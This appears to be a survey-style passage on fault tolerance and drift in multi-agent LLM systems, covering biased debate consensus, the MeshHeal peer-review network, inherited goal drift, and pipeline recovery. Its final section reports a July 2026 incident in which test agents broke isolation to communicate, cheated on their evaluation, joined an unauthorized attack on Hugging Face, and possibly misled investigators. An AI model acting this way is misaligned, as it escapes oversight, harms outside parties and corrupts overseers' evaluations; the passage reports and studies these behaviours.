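In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) had ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano discuss which shares to buy. When the temperature was below about 0.5, they settled on portfolios concentrated in American companies within one or two rounds. Debates at these temperatures also produced lower returns. Okawa's model predicts this lock-in when the influence of the other agents, multiplied by the number each agent reads, exceeds the temperature. Higher temperatures and sparser connections weakened the lock-in. So randomness, which destroys information in a memory, can keep agents from agreeing early on a wrong answer.

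Mixing different models reduces the correlation between their errors but does not eliminate it. Okawa compared groups of three identical agents with a group that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and a DeepSeek model. On a scale where −1 and 1 both mean unanimity, the groups of identical agents ended between −0.7 and 0.5 as Okawa varied the bias, and the mixed group ended between −0.5 and 0.2. Results from Minegishi and colleagues suggest that mixing helps less when one model is much stronger than the others, because the group tends to adopt that model's answer, and so probably its errors too. When they tested three models of about the same size from different families, no model clearly dominated, and the three won 39%, 36% and 25% of the runs.

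## Networks of AI agents that detect and repair drift

The agents in the previous section exchanged answers but did not check whether others had become unreliable. In *MeshHeal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a network whose agents check one another without a central controller. They adapted their three criteria for recovery from earlier research on fault tolerance in distributed systems, including Dijkstra's.

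These networks target gray failures, in which an agent keeps answering messages in the right format while the quality of its work drops and stays low. The cause may be a corrupted context, a stale memory, a broken tool or a change in the model behind the agent. Checking that the agent is online doesn't reveal the problem. A single wrong answer does not count as a gray failure, because healthy language models also make mistakes.

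Each agent consists of a language model and a controller, an ordinary program that keeps records and passes on work. A gray failure affects the model's work but not the controller. Dijkstra's token ring likewise assumes that faults leave the program intact, but here the assumption covers only the controller.

Every test task needs two abilities, and no single agent has both. In one task, the agents count the musical instruments in a list that also contains vegetables. One agent removes the vegetables and counts each kind of instrument, and another adds up the counts. To find the right partner, each controller stores its distance to the nearest agent with each ability, calculated the same way a machine calculates its distance in a shortest-path tree. When the network isolates an agent, it treats that agent as having no abilities, so the distances change and work goes to other agents.

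### Peer review at two speeds

The fast part of the design protects the current task. Each piece of work goes through a review before any other agent uses it:

1. A neighbour with the same ability and a good record scores the work from 0 to 1, three times independently. The median counts.
2. If the median is 0.40 or less, if the three scores differ widely, or if the agent is already under suspicion, two reviewers score the work separately, read each other's reasons and score it again. The average of their second scores counts.
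3. If that average is 0.40 or less, the reviewers write corrections, and one of them merges these into a version that replaces the original.

The rule about differing scores rarely applies because it requires a standard deviation of at least 0.55, and the standard deviation of three scores between 0 and 1 cannot exceed about 0.58. For example, scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 have a standard deviation and median of 0.5, so the work passes without further review.

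The slow part decides whether an agent should continue to receive work. The score stays on the record of the agent that produced the original, even if reviewers replaced its work. The agent's controller subtracts the score from the recent average of its healthy neighbours on the same type of task, which gives a shortfall. It averages the last eight shortfalls and calculates

z = (agent's average shortfall − median of its neighbours' average shortfalls) / spread,

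where the spread is the distance from the neighbours' median down to their 25th percentile, or 0.10 if that is larger. At z = 1.2 the agent becomes "watched", and two reviewers check everything it produces. If z is at least 2 at two updates in a row, the network isolates the agent.

In an audit, reviewers gave healthy agents an average score of 0.89 and degraded ones 0.08. Suppose an agent has eight good scores and its neighbours' shortfalls are all close to zero. Its first bad result raises z to about 1.0, the second to just over 2.0 and the third to about 3.0, so the network isolates it after the third.

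The comparison with neighbours prevents false alarms. With one pair of models, a fixed threshold on an agent's own scores isolated all four healthy agents, and a running total of low scores isolated two of them. With another pair, the running total missed one of the two degraded agents. The comparison with neighbours made no mistakes with either pair.

An isolated agent does no ordinary work, so its record could improve only through a separate test. After ten tasks it becomes eligible for a probe, a real task that a neighbour sends it and two reviewers check. If z is below 2 after a probe, the agent becomes "watched", and it returns to normal if z is later below 1.2.

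As written, this release rule is too lenient, because the controller keeps a separate record for each type of task but only one status for the agent. An agent isolated for bad algebra answers could return after a single bad geometry answer if its earlier geometry record was good, since one bad score in eight gives a z of only about 1. However, no degraded agent returned early in the five runs that tested recovery.

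### Accuracy, cost and size

The main test gave six agents reasoning puzzles, mathematics problems and exam questions from three benchmarks. Halfway through each run of 504 tasks, Chen and colleagues switched two agents from a strong model with 120 billion parameters to a weak one with 1 billion. They compared MeshHeal with five other systems. The last column counts tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

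| System | Accuracy before the fault | Accuracy after | Tokens per task after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeshHeal | 83.1% | 83.9% | 51,000 |
| Symphony: three parallel plans and a vote | 82.7% | 80.7% | 115,000 |
| SAC: three teams, filtering and a majority | 82.2% | 74.6% | 178,000 |
| RAPS: routing by reputation | 80.0% | 65.3% | 48,000 |
| AgentNet: routing by past results | 72.9% | 55.7% | 43,000 |
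| AutoGen: one central manager | 78.7% | 42.4% | 15,000 |

The two halves contain different questions, so MeshHeal's small rise after the fault means little. AutoGen did worst because one of the two degraded agents was its manager, which all work passed through.

MeshHeal's lead of 3.2 points over Symphony comes mostly from the exam questions, where it led by 7.2 points, compared with about 1 point on each of the other two benchmarks. In a longer run of mathematics tasks the lead was 0.6 points, and with a different pair of models Symphony was 0.4 points ahead. MeshHeal saved tokens more consistently, using roughly half as many as Symphony in all of these tests.

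The longer run also tested recovery, using two agents that degraded at different times and later got their strong model back. On average, the network isolated one agent 8 tasks after its fault began and the other after 12. In all five runs, both stayed isolated until their models were restored, and they returned to normal about 45 tasks later. Closure here means that a degraded agent stays excluded until it recovers, whereas Dijkstra used the term to mean that a correctly working system stays correct.

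Chen and colleagues then copied the six-agent pattern to make networks of 96, 288 and 576 agents, a third of them degraded. The network isolated every degraded agent at every size. With 576 agents and 0.88% of all possible links, or about five neighbours per agent, accuracy was 81.4%, against 80.8% when every agent could reach every other. This is strong evidence that the method works with local information. But the researchers built the sparse networks so that every agent had a healthy neighbour with the same ability, and some agents might lack such a neighbour in a network that grew without this planning.

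### Reviewers with the same fault

Peer comparison cannot detect a fault that all the peers share. Suppose an update to the underlying model lowers every agent's score from 0.89 to 0.08. Each agent still matches its neighbours, so its shortfall is zero and the network isolates none of them. The scores would fall this way only if the reviewers, which run the same damaged model, could still recognise bad work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the neighbours' scores still representing healthy performance. In the six-agent tests, every ability that a degraded agent had was also available from two healthy agents.

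Shared faults are a realistic danger when the agents are copies of one model. Of 32 wrong final answers sent for correction, reviewers fixed 15 and left 14 unchanged. They also made 1 of 32 right answers wrong.

The design also depends on honest controllers. Each agent's own controller keeps its record and announces its status, so a Byzantine agent could declare itself healthy. It could also claim abilities it lacks and attract work from a large area, much as a machine that falsely reports distance 0 attracts paths in a shortest-path tree.

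MeshHeal is not self-stabilizing in Dijkstra's sense. If a fault set every agent's status to "isolated", no agent would be eligible to review work or send probes, and the network would stay stuck forever. Chen and colleagues showed experimentally that the network recovers from the faults they tested, which is weaker than proving that it recovers from any state.

### Agents that inherit a drifted objective

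Reviewers in MeshHeal judge whether work is correct, but an agent can do competent work for the wrong purpose. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) studies agents that depart from the objective in their system prompt, the standing instruction an operator gives a model before any other text.

Their main experiment simulates a fund manager who buys stocks every quarter. The system prompt sets the objective, usually to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders push towards low emissions. The available stocks serve one aim or the other, never both. With A the money in stocks that serve the objective, M the money in stocks that serve the opposite aim and T the total budget, drift is

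0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T.

When the whole budget is invested, this is simply the share of money in the wrong stocks.

Menon and colleagues tested eight models or variants, all from 2024 and 2025. Under pressure alone, all but the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, showed little or no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then gave the other models a history in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted for 30 steps and let them continue for ten more. They ran each model ten times.

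They report results for each model and give no overall rate. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift, and their trades generally increased it. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before they answer usually identified the right objective but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right objective, and GPT-5-mini did so only when the prompt explicitly required the agent to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held.

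A second experiment instructed GPT-4o-mini to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then return to pursuing profit. Ten steps after the goal changed back, the newer models took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within the next ten steps. Most of the others recognised the new goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but failed to sell the green stocks they had inherited. They followed the right rule but did not repair the state left by earlier errors, whereas in Dijkstra's ring following the rule is enough to repair the state. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, found that research on agents with lasting memory focuses more on accumulating and retrieving stored state than on recovering from bad state.

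An agent's own history can also override its instructions. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The reasoning version of Claude switched reliably, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

A model's tendency to obey a system prompt over a contradictory user message did not predict whether it resisted drift. Qwen3-235B did well on a direct test of this tendency but often adopted drift, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did very badly on the test but resisted drift better in several settings.

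The test of a takeover under pressure used one drifted history from one model, so it doesn't show how other drifted histories would affect a successor. A smaller experiment, in which agents prioritized emergency room patients, suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting. The researchers also didn't test a network in which several neighbours could outvote a drifted agent.

### Recovering what an earlier agent lost

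An agent can correct an inherited error only if it has something to check the error against. *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four agents in a line. The first extracts the facts from an arithmetic problem, the second sets up the calculation, the third computes, and the fourth formats the answer. Each agent after the first normally sees only the previous agent's message.

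Bu and colleagues inserted a false step and a wrong value into the first agent's output. They then showed the original problem to none, one, two or all three of the later agents, using the same 120 problems in each setting and keeping everything else the same. "Re-derivability" is their term for how much of what an agent needs it can rebuild from the original problem. The table gives the accuracy in each setting, with the two fault columns calculated from the ratios they report.

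| Model | No fault, problem hidden | Fault, problem hidden | Fault, problem shown to three agents | No fault, problem shown to three agents | One agent solves it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% | 20.8% | 60.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 20.0% | 57.5% | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Phi-4 | 83.3% | 19.2% | 58.3% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0% | 13.3% | 36.7% | 38.3% | 51.7% |

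Letting agents see the problem roughly tripled accuracy under the fault for all four models, though the fault did not detectably reduce Llama's accuracy. Most of the benefit came from the first agent that saw the problem. With Qwen3-14B, the faulty line kept 37% of its fault-free accuracy when the problem was hidden and 76% when only the second agent saw it. Showing the problem to that agent used about 60 extra tokens per problem.

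Longer prompts alone do not explain the improvement. Qwen3-14B kept 69% of its fault-free accuracy with the full text of the problem, but only 22% when the researchers replaced every word with a blank, although the two prompts were almost equally long.

Adding an inspector to the line helped only if the inspector was given the problem. This raised accuracy by 36 to 61 points compared with an inspector without it. With the two Qwen models, the inspector without the problem changed no answers. Giving each agent the full history of earlier messages did not solve the difficulty either, because the history contained the faulty message.

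Even when the agents could see the problem, they did not recover fully. Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 60% with the fault and almost 87% without it. Replacing the faulty message with an uninformative line raised accuracy by 21 points for Phi-4 and 13 points for Llama.

The experiment covers only arithmetic, with one kind of fault and small open models whose reasoning mode was off. A single agent also beat the ordinary line on three of the four models. Bu and colleagues describe the successful repair as effectively a single model call, because an agent with the whole problem can largely ignore the line.

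### A fixed instruction or a passed message

These results suggest that an objective is safer in an instruction that every agent can reread than in messages passed from agent to agent. Suppose a hundred agents pass an objective down a line, and each garbles it with probability 1%. The objective reaches the end intact with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each agent instead reads the same fixed instruction and misreads it with probability 1%, each has the right objective with probability 99%. The message decays along the line like von Neumann's single memory unit, because no agent can compare it with an intact source.

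A fixed instruction makes recovery possible but does not guarantee it. In the fund-manager experiments, several models followed the drifted history even though the system prompt was present throughout. Gács built his automaton's program into the transition function because faults could alter a stored copy. Other agents' messages cannot change the text of a system prompt, but the model reads both together, and the messages can outweigh the prompt. If the instruction is wrong, rereading it spreads the mistake to every agent.

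An agent may also need to infer details that its instruction leaves out, such as when an answer is good enough. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe a verifier in an information-search team that kept rejecting answers that already met the goal. They added a supervisor that sees the overall goal, watches the work and intervenes when it seems to stray. In a team of five roles, an untrained supervisor made results worse. After training that rewarded interventions for improving the final outcome, the supervisor raised performance by 5.34 points. The supervisor is a central controller, so a fault in it could mislead the whole team.

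### The July 2026 incident

The largest documented case of AI agents collectively departing from their instructions took place at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing agents' ability to exploit software vulnerabilities and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

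The attack grew out of a joint effort to cheat on the test. Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve in the required way, and they were looking for information about how OpenAI would score them. Most drifted despite having an intact source, since their instructions stated the permitted method. The investigators found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task.

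According to Redwood Research's edition of the report (2026), over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly took part. The agents got information and means from messages that most would not have had alone, and some assigned work to others. The investigators concluded that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached separately.

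It is harder to tell how much the messages changed what the agents wanted to do. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal model, and many already had the same reason to cheat before they read any messages. Their shared disposition and situation could explain much of the agreement. The data also cover only the agents that used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and there was no comparison group of similar agents without a board. So the 90% figure does not measure the rate at which deviations spread from one agent to the next. The board was also open to every agent that found it, whereas errors in a cellular automaton must spread from neighbour to neighbour.

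The agents corrected some of one another's errors. They used signals to pause or veto risky changes to shared work, and some began signing messages cryptographically after confusion over who had sent one. These checks improved their coordination but not their compliance with the original instructions, so a group can repair its work well and still preserve the wrong objective.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Those agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. The investigators found errors in the agents' analysis and could not rule out that some of it was deliberately misleading.
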